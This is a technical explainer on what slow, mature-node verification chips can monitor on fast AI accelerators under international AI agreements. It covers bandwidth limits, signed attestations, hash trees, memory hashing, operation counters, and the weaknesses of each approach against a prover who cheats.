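# What slow, mature-node verification chips can monitor on fast AI accelerators

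## The speed gap between a mature-node module and an AI accelerator

A verification module is a small trusted chip that monitors or controls an AI accelerator on behalf of the parties to an agreement. The accelerator is a leading-edge chip, typically a data-centre GPU, that trains or runs AI models. States that agree to limit or supervise large AI projects would want to check each other's compliance. Much of the thinking about verification has focused on hardware because these projects occupy thousands of accelerators for months. The prover is the party whose computing is checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A module might sign statements about what an accelerator is running, count its operations, log its power draw, or encrypt and inspect its traffic. The amount of data the module must handle varies greatly between these jobs, and largely determines which of them a chip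 made on an old process can do.

Accelerators already contain security features, and using them would avoid the need for extra hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists these features as one of six possible layers of verification, and the one that gives the clearest view of what the chip is doing. However, the paper warns that the verifier may not trust the supplier and that insecure chips may need to be replaced entirely. Devices outside the accelerator avoid part of this problem because both sides can vet them, engineers can optimise them for security, and some versions could be fitted to accelerators already in service. The paper adds that external devices have their own technical problems and that many of them do not exist yet.

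One well-developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which pairs a monitoring processor with an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that such a processor can be much easier to audit than a full accelerator system. It can be smaller and simpler, and its designers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets.

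### Why an old manufacturing process

Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes, or nodes, after a length in nanometres. Mature nodes, here those of 28 to 180 nm, are older processes that many foundries offer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the main reason for preferring them, which is that their chips are easier to inspect. There is no known non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip, which are spread over dozens of layers. Destructive imaging destroys the chip, and since no method exists for proving two chips identical, a clean result on one doesn't show that another is clean. States could supervise the factory instead, but the leading firms and their governments guard those processes as commercial and military secrets. Simpler chips made at much larger nodes could be imaged reliably,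 and a party that distrusts one foundry can take the design to another. However, mature-node chips are slower. Harack and colleagues expect this penalty to be most acute in AI chips and the hardware that connects them, which a verification module has to work alongside.

Mature-node chips are easier to inspect, but inspection is still not conclusive. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) examines electron-microscope images of four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. At every node, the study found pairs of standard cells, the ready-made logic blocks from which designers assemble a chip, that look the same but perform different functions. Most pairs were logical inversions, such as a gate and its negation, and the 28 nm library was markedly the worst. To demonstrate the risk, the team designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open processor core, that raises an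 attacker's privileges and that this kind of imaging does not reveal.

Designers can counter that attack by using software to find the look-alike pairs in advance and leaving them out of a high-assurance chip, with little effect on area or performance. This does not protect against a foundry that alters the doping of individual transistors, which Dorschel and colleagues exclude from their threat model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

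These results suggest that a module designer who moves from 90 nm to 28 nm gains speed and room for more circuits but loses some of the inspectability that was the reason for using an old process. The image study tested no nodes older than 90 nm, so any claim that 130 and 180 nm chips are even easier to inspect is an extrapolation.

### How fast an accelerator moves data

An accelerator has several routes for data, and their speeds differ by many orders of magnitude. The fastest connects it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the accelerator die in the same package. The next fastest is the scale-up link, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which is the fastest connection between accelerators in a server or rack. PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a server, links the accelerator to other devices. The network interface controller (NIC) connects to the scale-out network,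 which joins servers and racks. The management bus is by far the slowest route, a simple connection that housekeeping chips use to read temperatures and voltages and pass commands.

Petrie and Aarne take their memory and link figures from the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022, and their NIC figure from the newer ConnectX-8. NVIDIA publishes per-GPU figures for Rubin, its 2026 chip, on the product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The management-bus row gives a typical nominal rate, which is unsourced and meant only as a rough guide.

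| Route | H100 generation (Petrie and Aarne) | Rubin, 2026 (NVIDIA) | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | reads and writes together, over shared wires |
| Scale-up link (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3 TB/s | both directions added |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | no figure listed | both directions added |
| NIC | 100 GB/s | 450 GB/s | one direction in the H100 column, both in the Rubin column |
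| Management bus | about 0.0001 GB/s (uncited) | about 0.0001 GB/s (uncited) | one direction at a time |

Manufacturers often add the two directions of a link together, which doubles the quoted bandwidth. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* describes the Rubin NVLink figure as bidirectional and lists the H100's 900 GB/s in the same series, so the rates each way are about 1.5 TB/s for Rubin and 450 GB/s for the H100. The H100's PCIe connection likewise carries 64 GB/s each way. Network engineers usually count only one direction. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the ConnectX-9 NIC 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, or 200 GB/s, while NVIDIA labels its own 450 GB/s figure bi-directional. A module that checks only outgoing traffic has to handle half the bidirectional figure.

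NVIDIA gives no PCIe rate for Rubin. In a Vera Rubin system, the GPUs connect to their CPU through a separate NVIDIA link, which NVIDIA rates at 1.8 TB/s for a unit of two GPUs and one CPU. Some traffic that a module could once have observed on PCIe therefore runs over a much faster link.

These figures can change even after a product's launch. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in September 2026 NVIDIA cut Rubin's published memory rate from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and its NVLink rate from 3.6 to 3 TB/s without an announcement. At the same time, it raised the scale-out figure by 12.5 per cent in most configurations. Hardwareluxx lists AMD's competing MI455X at 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s between accelerators, both higher than Rubin's revised rates.

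The cuts do not change the trend. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose about 6.4 times and NVLink bandwidth 3.3 times. Rubin's NVLink carries as much data as the H100's memory did four years earlier. A module that kept up with NVLink in 2022 would have to be more than three times faster to keep up in 2026. Petrie and Aarne count this need for upgrades as a drawback of any monitoring component in the main data path; a passive measuring device can go longer without an upgrade.

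### How fast a mature-node chip runs

Chips made on old processes can run faster than "tens to hundreds of megahertz". The product figures here are approximate, uncited and for orientation only. At 180 nm, Intel's Pentium III reached 1 GHz in 2000, with an external bus of about 1 GB/s. At 130 nm, the Pentium 4 passed 3 GHz with a bus of about 4 GB/s, and at 65 nm, the Core 2 Duo ran at 3 GHz with a bus of almost 11 GB/s. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28 nm accelerator, ran at only 700 MHz, with a PCIe connection of roughly 16 GB/s each way and about 34 GB/s to its memory. Simple chips are much slower. SiFive's FE310, a small open-design microcontroller at 180 nm, runs at around 320 MHz and has only low-speed serial ports.

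The desktop processors got their speed from long pipelines, large caches and heavily tuned circuits, which took tens of millions of transistors in the older chips and hundreds of millions in the Core 2 Duo. An inspector would have to account for all of this. For a chip that rival states must understand down to the gate, a simple design like the microcontroller's makes more sense. A verification module's low clock rate is therefore due partly to the mature process and partly to the simple design.

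The worked examples use a hypothetical reference module. It has a 200 MHz clock, a 32-bit internal bus, one hash core (a circuit that reduces any amount of data to a short fingerprint) and one core for AES, the standard cipher for bulk encryption. The numbers are round so that readers can scale the results up or down.

### Clock, copies and pins

How much data a chip can handle depends on its clock speed, how many circuits it can run in parallel, and how fast its pins can move data in and out. A shortfall in any one of these limits the whole chip, even if the other two are sufficient.

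A circuit's clock sets how many steps it takes per second, so at 200 MHz one step lasts 5 nanoseconds. In that time the H100's memory can move 15,000 bytes and Rubin's can move 96,000, while a 32-bit bus moves four bytes. Bus speed rises only in proportion to the clock, so at 1 GHz the same bus would still be 750 times slower than the H100's memory.

Parallel circuits can make up for a slow clock, and accelerators themselves depend on them. Google's 28 nm chip could do useful AI work at 700 MHz because it held 65,536 small multipliers. Chip area limits this approach. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* notes that an older process such as 130 nm cannot pack transistors as tightly as a newer one. If node names were true lengths, a circuit at 180 nm would take up about 41 times the area it needs at 28 nm, or (180/28)². Real processes do not scale so neatly, but the ratio shows roughly how much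 parallelism a designer loses at the oldest end of the range.

Recent changes in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) show the same constraint. Each HBM stack has a base die at the bottom with circuits for testing the memory. In the previous generation, manufacturers made this die on a memory process, and Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) report in *ISSCC 2026* that tight limits on power and area restricted the test engine to a small set of fixed patterns. For HBM4, the current generation, Samsung moved the base die to SF4, an advanced logic process, and the test engine can now run programmable patterns at the full speed of the memory interface. SK Hynix chose TSMC's N12 process for its base die, which is also well beyond the mature range. A monitoring circuit there would face much the same demands as the test engine, but would have to meet them on an older process.

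Pins are the hardest limit to get around, because adding logic inside a chip doesn't increase the rate at which data arrives. According to TechRadar, the HBM4 standard allows up to 8 Gb/s per pin over 2,048 data pins, or about 2 TB/s per stack. Samsung demonstrated up to 13 Gb/s per pin and 3.3 TB/s per stack, according to Ahmad and colleagues. For Rubin, ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* gives a final speed of 9.375 Gb/s per pin across eight stacks. Those stacks have 16,384 data pins in total, which gives the 19.2 TB/s in the table.

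Suppose the reference module takes in one bit per pin per clock cycle, or 200 Mb/s. It would then need 47 pins to match a single Rubin memory pin and 768,000 to match the whole interface. Matching the H100's 3 TB/s would take 120,000. Serial links can raise the rate per pin well above the core clock, by an amount that depends on the node. They use SerDes circuits, which convert parallel data into a fast serial signal at the chip's edge and back again. These circuits are difficult even for the leading firms. Hardwareluxx reports that NVIDIA cut Rubin's NVLink speed, apparently mainly because of signal integrity problems.

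HBM's data wires run inside the accelerator's package, so a separate module on the circuit board cannot attach to them, whatever its speed. Petrie and Aarne consider placing a monitoring component on the die, in a chiplet beside it, or within the HBM, and note that space there is tight because the layout affects memory latency.

### Two tests for any monitoring task

A quick calculation is often enough to rule a task in or out. The first test concerns volume:

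throughput = clock × bytes per cycle × copies

The resulting throughput has to be at least the data rate of the task. "Bytes per cycle" means the average number of bytes a circuit processes per clock cycle, whatever the width of its input. For example, a circuit that takes 64 cycles to process a 64-byte block averages one byte per cycle. The pins also have to sustain the task's data rate, or the logic has to wait for data.

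The reference module's bus rate is 200 million cycles per second × 4 bytes × 1 copy, or 800 MB/s. The H100's memory moves about 3 TB/s, which is 3,750 times as much. The H100's total NVLink bandwidth is 1,125 times the module's rate, its PCIe bandwidth is 160 times, and a 100 GB/s NIC is 125 times. For Rubin, the multiples are 24,000 for memory, 3,750 for NVLink and about 560 for the network in both directions. The management bus is slower than the module. It typically runs at 1 Mbit/s, or 125 kilobytes per second, and the module could handle 6,400 times that.

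A more ambitious design than the reference module, running at 500 MHz with four copies of a 64-byte-wide data path, would have an internal throughput of 128 GB/s. In principle, that is enough for one direction of a 100 GB/s NIC, provided that the pins can carry data that fast. The same design is still 23 times too slow for the H100's memory and 150 times too slow for Rubin's. A mature-node chip therefore can't keep up with HBM under any reasonable assumption, but whether it can keep up with the network depends on how large and complex a module the parties will accept.

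Many monitoring tasks involve little data but a fair amount of work on each item, and for them a second test applies:

events per second × cycles per event ≤ clock

An event can be a sensor reading, a request for a signature or the arrival of a packet. If a module reads a counter 1,000 times a second and spends 2,000 cycles on each reading, it uses 2 million cycles per second, or one per cent of a 200 MHz clock. A NIC that receives 100 GB/s in 4,096-byte packets takes in about 24 million packets per second, which leaves the reference module eight cycles for each. Eight cycles might be enough to compare one header field with a stored value, but not to search a table or do any serious cryptography. If several identical circuits share the work, the number of cycles available per second is the clock rate multiplied by the number of circuits.

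A task has to pass both tests. A stream of one million one-byte commands per second is only 1 MB/s, which the bus carries easily. But if each command takes 1,000 cycles to check, the module would need a 1 GHz clock.

### Throughput and response time

Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per second, and response time is how long a single item takes from start to finish. Adding copies of a circuit increases throughput but doesn't change response time, just as opening more checkout tills serves more customers per hour without making any cashier faster.

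The speed gap matters wherever data has to wait for the module. Suppose a module needs 100 cycles, or half a microsecond at 200 MHz, to approve each packet. In that time a 100 GB/s NIC receives another 50,000 bytes, which a buffer has to hold. Every packet also arrives half a microsecond late, and adding parallel approval circuits does not shorten that delay. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include minimal impact on the interconnect's latency and throughput. They roughly guess that 1 to 2 per cent of extra cost would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances.

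Other tasks have a deadline but involve very little data. Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures that derive a secret key from the physical properties of their walls, so that breaking in corrupts the key. Generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks, so they suggest adding active sensors that respond in closer to a millisecond. The reference module runs 200,000 cycles in a millisecond, so its old process is no handicap for a deadline of that length.

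### The data path and the control path

The data path is the route that the workload's data takes through memory, links and network. The control path is the low-rate route for commands, keys, counters, permissions and sensor readings. All the unfavourable ratios above apply to the data path.

Petrie and Aarne list several sources of information that a monitoring processor could use, and these divide fairly cleanly between the data path and the control path. Memory contents and network traffic lie on the data path. Performance counters and power measurements can reach the module over the control path, because the accelerator or a sensor has already condensed billions of events into a few numbers. A small amount of control data can also govern a much larger flow of data. A 256-bit encryption key crosses the reference module's bus in eight cycles, or 40 nanoseconds, and the link that depends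 on it may carry hundreds of gigabytes every second.

A slow module can still handle small amounts of data from the data path. Petrie and Aarne point out that NVIDIA supports direct reads of HBM by third-party devices, so a module on PCIe could in principle copy an accelerator's memory. The copy would take the reference module 100 seconds for an H100's 80 GB and six minutes for Rubin's 288 GB. In 100 seconds, the H100 could move 300 TB to and from its memory, 3,750 times the memory's capacity. Unless the accelerator pauses, the copy mixes contents from different moments and may not match any state the memory was ever in.

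Readings taken over the control path are harder to trust. Petrie and Aarne consider the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a replaceable card for managing servers, as a possible home for a monitoring processor. It is easy to swap, the accelerator's performance depends on it less than on other parts, and it already has access to information such as power usage. But it sits off the main data path, so an attacker may find its readings easier to fake. Even direct memory reads pass through several components, and a sophisticated prover might spoof them. An interlock, a trusted component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass, receives the traffic directly and so depends much less on what the accelerator reports. But it must run at line rate, the full speed of the link, and the reference module is at least a hundred times too slow for that.

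## Signing attestations

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, its software or its measurements. To produce one, the module takes in only a few hundred bytes and outputs a few thousand, but computing the signature takes hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of clock cycles. Whether a mature-node module is fast enough therefore depends mainly on how many signatures the verifier requests.

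A module could sign, for example, the workload certificates discussed by Baker and colleagues. A workload certificate is a hardware-backed record of the models, data and code that a developer used. Baker and colleagues argue that most rules on large-scale AI raise the same problem of identifying these so that someone can test them. In their on-chip layer, the accelerator's own security features would ensure that it logs traces of its activity. A separate module could sign the record instead.

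A simple hypothetical certificate might contain the accelerator's identity, a sequence number, start and end times, a count of operations, the hash of the previous certificate, and a random number from the verifier. Four more hashes would identify the code, the training data, and the model at the start and end of the period. If the hashes, the identity, and the random number take 32 bytes each, and the other four fields take 8 bytes each, the certificate would be 256 bytes. The hashes identify the files without disclosing them, so a developer can commit to a model in the certificate and later reveal it only to a test that both sides accept.

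### One attestation, step by step

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a fresh 32-byte random number. Without it, the prover could record one good attestation and replay it indefinitely.
2. The module gathers the measurement, which here means the operation count and the four hashes.
3. The hash core reduces the 256-byte certificate, including the challenge, to 32 bytes. SHA-256, the most common hash function, processes data in 64-byte blocks, and with its compulsory padding the certificate fills five. At 65 cycles per block that is 325 cycles, or 1.6 microseconds at 200 MHz.
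4. The module signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. It also confirms that the challenge is the one it sent and that the sequence number follows the last, and it compares the hashes with what the prover declared.

Ordinary computers already do something similar with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs. Its registers hold measurements of the software that the machine loads, and the machine cannot simply overwrite them. The TPM hashes each new measurement together with the register's old value, so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. The TPM can then sign the registers on request. Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips, has a hardware command for signing such registers with a post-quantum algorithm, according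 to CHIPS Alliance's *Adams Bridge spec*.

The parties also have to agree on the exact signature format. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a hardware signing device, points out that the post-quantum standard ML-DSA has one mode that signs the message itself and another that signs a hash of it. A verifier that assumes the wrong mode will reject a genuine signature.

### How long a signature takes

Most secure chips today use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method whose signatures are 64 bytes long on the common P-256 curve. A large quantum computer could recover an ECDSA private key from its public key. Whoever held the private key could then forge backdated certificates, which would put a treaty's old records at risk as well as new ones. ML-DSA, the main standardised replacement, comes in three strengths, ML-DSA-44, -65 and -87, with signatures of about 2.4 to 4.6 kB.

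ML-DSA signing times vary because the algorithm generates candidate signatures until it finds one that won't leak information about the key. This takes about four or five attempts on average, but some signatures take many more.

There are published timings for several kinds of chip. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM (TPM 2.0)* lists measurements on ten discrete (separate-chip) TPMs. TES Electronic Solutions' *ECDSA IP Core Product Brief* (2025) gives a vendor figure for a small core at 180 nm, the oldest end of the mature range. Microchip's *12.2 Performance*, a page of product documentation, covers a security block inside a microcontroller. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) timed ML-DSA in software on the RP2040, a cheap general-purpose microcontroller without cryptographic circuits.

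OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, is especially relevant because the flexHEG proposals recommend open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra for the monitoring processor (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Abdulrahman, Oberhansl and colleagues simulated ML-DSA on the chip's arithmetic co-processor, with and without extra circuits (*Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan*). lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains OpenTitan, has since published a version hardened against eavesdropping on the chip's power draw (*A side-channel-hardened hardware-accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan*).

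| Chip or design | Node and clock | Signature | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA core (TES Electronic Solutions) | 180 nm, up to 8 MHz | ECDSA | 88.5 ms | vendor figure |
| Infineon SLB9672 TPM (wolfSSL) | not stated | ECDSA P-256 | 35.6 ms | measured |
| ST33KTPM2X TPM (wolfSSL) | not stated | ECDSA P-256 | 25.3 ms | measured |
| Microcontroller security block (Microchip) | node not stated, 150 MHz | ECDSA P-256 | 2.9 ms | vendor figure |
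| RP2040, software only (*Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+*) | 40 nm (uncited), 125 MHz | ML-DSA-44 to -87 | 159 to 355 ms | measured, mean |
| OpenTitan, more memory only (Abdulrahman and colleagues) | 100 MHz target | ML-DSA-44 to -87 | 26 to 62 ms | simulated, median |
| OpenTitan, extra circuits (Abdulrahman and colleagues) | 100 MHz target | ML-DSA-44 to -87 | 4 to 9 ms | simulated, median |
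| OpenTitan, next generation, hardened (lowRISC) | 200 MHz | ML-DSA-87 | about 16 ms | 800,000 cycles per attempt, about four attempts |

P-256 signing took between 17 and 190 ms across all ten TPMs. wolfSSL lists speeds such as 43 MHz beside the chips, but these appear to be bus speeds, since the entry for one chip on a slower type of bus is 400 kHz. The TPM timings are therefore weak evidence of how fast a chip with a given node or clock can sign. *Future of PQC on OpenTitan* gives about 420,000 cycles for elliptic curves on OpenTitan, or 4.2 ms at 100 MHz. This figure is probably for verifying a signature, because the context is firmware checking. On the Microchip part, verifying and signing take almost the same time.

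Specialised circuits matter more than clock speed for signing speed. The RP2040 has a faster clock than OpenTitan's 100 MHz target but takes nearly 40 times as long as the extended OpenTitan design to produce an ML-DSA-87 signature. Abdulrahman and colleagues report that their extensions add less than 12 per cent more logic cells to the co-processor and less than 2 per cent to the whole chip, so an inspector has little extra to examine.

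Memory is a bigger problem. The simulated signing routines needed between 50 and 124 kB of working memory, but the co-processor in the first OpenTitan chip has only 4 KiB. lowRISC reorganised the calculation to fit in 32 KiB. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the project's technical committee approved the new hardware in December 2025, and engineers then began adding it to the design. The fast ML-DSA figures therefore describe future chips. The hardened version also lacks protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage or clock to make it miscalculate. A prover that has the module in its own building could attempt this.

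The reference module has no circuits for signature arithmetic, so it would have to sign in software, as the RP2040 does. On the RP2040, an ML-DSA-87 signature took 44 million cycles on average, or 222 ms at 200 MHz. One signature in a hundred would take about 0.7 seconds or more. With a co-processor like the next OpenTitan's, the average would fall to 16 ms.

### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

If a verifier wants one attestation a minute from each of 100,000 accelerators, and each accelerator has its own module, then each module has to sign once a minute. In software, this averages about 740,000 cycles per second, or 0.4 per cent of the 200 MHz clock. With the co-processor, it uses less than 0.03 per cent. Even the slowest TPM in the wolfSSL list would be busy with ECDSA for 0.3 per cent of the time.

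The verifier must check the signatures from all the modules, which is 100,000/60, or about 1,667, per second. It can use modern computers for this if it trusts them. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) measured hybrid signatures, which attach an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature to the same message so that a forger would have to break both. Checking a pair with ML-DSA-44 took 79 microseconds. At that speed, checking one second's attestations takes 0.13 seconds of computing. If all the modules reported at once, checking their signatures would take about eight seconds, so it makes sense to stagger the challenges.

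Each certificate with its two signatures is about 2.7 kB. The fleet therefore sends the verifier about 4.6 MB per second, or 144 TB a year if the verifier keeps everything.

The post-quantum method SLH-DSA, whose security rests only on hash functions, took 279 ms per signature in the same blockchain study, over a thousand times as long as ML-DSA-44. OpenTitan's makers still chose it for checking firmware at start-up, and *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* reports that the first chip samples already supported it. A chip that only checks its firmware never has to sign, and verifying an SLH-DSA signature is much faster than making one. ML-DSA signatures are also faster to verify than to make, taking about a third as long on the RP2040, which helps a module that receives signed licences to run.

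### One signature for thousands of log entries

A verifier might want more detail than one certificate per minute provides, such as an entry for every program that the accelerator starts. If an accelerator generates 4,096 entries in a minute, the reference module would need 15 minutes to sign each one in software. Even with the co-processor, it would need 66 seconds, so it would fall behind.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this by covering all the entries with one signature. The module hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048 hashes. After 12 rounds of pairing, a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so signing the root covers the whole batch.

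If each entry is 100 bytes long, it fills two SHA-256 blocks after padding, as does each pair of hashes. The tree has 4,096 entries and 4,095 pairs, so hashing them takes 16,382 blocks and about 1.06 million cycles, or 5.3 ms. One software signature brings the total to about 227 ms, compared with 15 minutes for signing each entry separately.

To prove later that an entry was in the batch, the prover supplies the entry and the 12 neighbouring hashes (384 bytes) along its path to the root. The verifier recomputes the path and compares the result with the signed root. The verifier does not need to see any other entry, which is useful when the log contains trade secrets.

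The module needs very little memory for this. It can build the tree as entries arrive, keeping at most one unpaired hash per level, and leave the full log on the prover's ordinary disks. If the prover altered a stored entry, the entry would no longer hash to the root, but the prover can still delete the log or refuse to produce it. The agreement would have to treat a missing entry as a violation, or at least as grounds for an inspection.

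Batching also means that until the module signs the root, nothing outside it commits the prover to the entries, so a prover could cut the power to erase a batch it wants to hide. If the module advanced a counter each time it opened a batch, and kept the counter in memory that survives a power loss, the count would at least show that a batch had disappeared. Including the previous root in each new batch links the batches in order.

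### Hashing an accelerator's memory

In the setup described so far, the module receives hashes of the model and code from elsewhere. A more cautious verifier would want the module to compute these hashes itself from the accelerator's memory, but its old process node seriously limits its ability to do so.

SHA-256 puts each 64-byte block through 64 rounds. A compact core does one round per cycle and needs about one more cycle to finish the block, which gives:

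200 million cycles per second × 64 bytes ÷ 65 cycles ≈ 197 MB/s

At that rate, hashing an H100's 80 GB takes 406 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, and hashing Rubin's 288 GB takes 24 minutes. This estimate is slightly optimistic. Microchip lists a commercial part at 1,010 Mb/s (126 MB/s) when clocked at 150 MHz, or about 76 cycles per block. Scaled to 200 MHz, that part would need almost eight minutes for the H100.

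These times hold only if data reaches the hash core fast enough. The reference module's 800 MB/s bus is fast enough, but many security chips have only a simple serial connection. A one-bit link at 24 MHz carries 3 MB/s, so moving 80 GB takes 7.4 hours. The fastest TPM in the wolfSSL list hashed 137 kB/s, including the transfer, and would need about a week for the same 80 GB.

More hash cores would help until the bus is full. SHA-256 cannot split one long message between cores, because each block depends on the result of the previous one, but the module can divide the memory into pieces and combine their hashes in a tree. Four cores would use the whole bus and hash the H100's memory in 102 seconds. Going faster would also require more bus and pin bandwidth, and finishing in one second would take 406 cores and an 80 GB/s connection.

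As with a plain copy of the memory, the accelerator has to pause until the module finishes hashing. One seven-minute pause a day would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's time, below Petrie and Aarne's rough threshold of 1 to 2 per cent. One pause an hour would take up 11 per cent. Over the 3 MB/s link, even a daily hash would take up 31 per cent of the day. A mature-node module with a fast enough connection could therefore hash an accelerator's memory as an occasional inspection, but not with every attestation.

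NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which shields a workload from other hardware and software in the server, currently blocks outside devices from reading the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne say that NVIDIA might have to modify the mode to allow such reads, and that it might need to do so anyway to make the mode efficient across several servers.

### When the accelerator hashes and the module signs

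The usual solution is to have the accelerator compute the hash. An H100 can read all its memory in 27 ms. Hashing the contents would take longer, but the H100 can work on many pieces at once. It then sends the module the 32-byte hash, which takes about 11 microseconds over the 3 MB/s link. The module adds the hash to the certificate and signs it.

The drawback is that the signature now proves only that the module received that hash. A developer could declare one model, train another, and keep a copy of the declared model in the server's ordinary memory. When a challenge arrives, the developer's software hashes that copy and sends the result to the module, which signs a certificate. The certificate passes every check the verifier can make, because the signature, challenge and sequence number are correct and the hash matches the declared model.

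Mixing the challenge into the hash helps only a little. The challenge has to come before the data, so that the prover must process the whole model again each time. If it comes last, the prover can hash the declared model once, save the 32-byte intermediate state, and complete the calculation for any later challenge without the model. Putting the challenge first shows that the prover still has the model somewhere, but not that it is in the accelerator's memory or that the accelerator is using it. Memory pinging, which the section on hashing data-centre traffic covers, tries to establish where the model is by timing the answers.

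Attackers can exploit the same gap in ordinary PCs. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work with a small device that sits between a TPM and its socket. The device can intercept messages and interfere with the measurements that enter the TPM's registers. The TPM then puts a valid signature on the false values. A module on a circuit board inside the prover's data centre is open to the same attack unless the enclosure protects the wires or the accelerator authenticates what it sends.

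Authentication requires a trusted component at the accelerator's end. One candidate is the accelerator's firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip. With secure boot, a chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection stops it from loading an older version with known flaws. A hashing routine in such firmware would be harder to replace than ordinary software. But as Petrie and Aarne note, auditors may struggle to verify firmware on a proprietary chip, and secure boot does not stop every physical attack. The verifier would also have to trust the leading-edge hardware, which the separate module was supposed to make unnecessary.

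### True certificates and missing certificates

A certificate is reliable only if the module's private key stays secret, and certification by a testing laboratory does not guarantee secrecy. Svenda and colleagues examined 78 TPM firmware versions from six manufacturers and found several previously unreported leaks. In the worst case, which affected some Intel firmware, an attacker could calculate the private key from nine signatures without access to the chip's timing or power draw. A module that signs once a minute would produce that many signatures in nine minutes. TPM code is generally closed, so outsiders have to find such flaws by experiment. An open module design would let both sides look for flaws beforehand, but they would still have to confirm that the manufactured chip matches the design.

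The hashes must also describe what the accelerator actually ran. That depends on the hashing routine, the connection to the module, and the system software, which decides what to load into memory and when to run it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A correct hash identifies a program's file but not what the program does. Even with trustworthy system software that can see the accelerator's programs and memory, the verifier still has to work out what the code does and where the model and data are, and the developer may have disguised them.

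Checking that the records are complete is a separate problem. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish verifying declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones. Within a single module's records, the sequence numbers and chained hashes expose a deleted certificate. The start and end times should also leave no gaps, so the module must certify idle periods too. If a module stops issuing certificates, the verifier cannot tell from the signatures whether it has failed or the prover has disconnected it. If 0.1 per cent of a 100,000-accelerator fleet were down for repairs at any time, 100 modules would issue no certificates for that reason alone, and the verifier would need a way to confirm that those accelerators were off.

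An accelerator can also do more work than its certificates report. To catch this, the verifier could add up the declared computation and compare the total with an independent estimate of what the hardware did, for example from its power consumption. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The method covers only data centres the verifier knows about. An accelerator without a module produces no certificates and leaves no gap in any certificate sequence, so the verifier needs other ways to find hidden sites, such as intelligence work, whistleblowers and satellite images.

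## Metering computation and stopping it at a limit

A slow chip cannot by itself count the operations reported in a workload certificate. An accelerator like the H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, or five million in each clock cycle of the reference module. Counters inside the accelerator must therefore count the operations. The module reads these counters from time to time, adds up the readings and signs the total. If the module can also stop the accelerator, it can enforce an agreed limit on the total.

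Suitable counters already exist. According to Ansari, who draws on a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues from the US research institute RAND, the H100 counts its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Programmers use such counters to find out why their software runs slowly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that signs its own meter readings. If a separate module signs the readings instead, the accelerator only has to send them.

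### Reading the counter before it wraps

An n-bit counter wraps to zero after 2ⁿ counts. The module can correct for this by subtracting the old reading from the new one and adding 2ⁿ if the result is negative. This works only if there are fewer than 2ⁿ counts between readings, so the module has to read the counter more often than it wraps. The time allowed between readings depends on the counter's width and on what it counts. The last column assumes a 1.7 GHz clock.

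| Counter width | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 10¹⁶ operations per second | Clock cycles at 1.7 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 microseconds | 0.43 microseconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 48 bits | 0.28 seconds | 0.028 seconds | 46 hours |
| 64 bits | 5.1 hours | 31 minutes | 344 years |

One 8-byte reading per second is enough for a 64-bit counter, and even the management bus, at 125 kilobytes per second, could carry over 15,000 times as much. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 48-bit counter wraps three and a half times between one-second readings, so the module would record only 1.56 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 16 per cent of the work, even without tampering. Ten readings per second would fix this and use 80 bytes per second. A 32-bit operation counter wraps too quickly for the module to track, so the accelerator would have to extend it with a wider counter.

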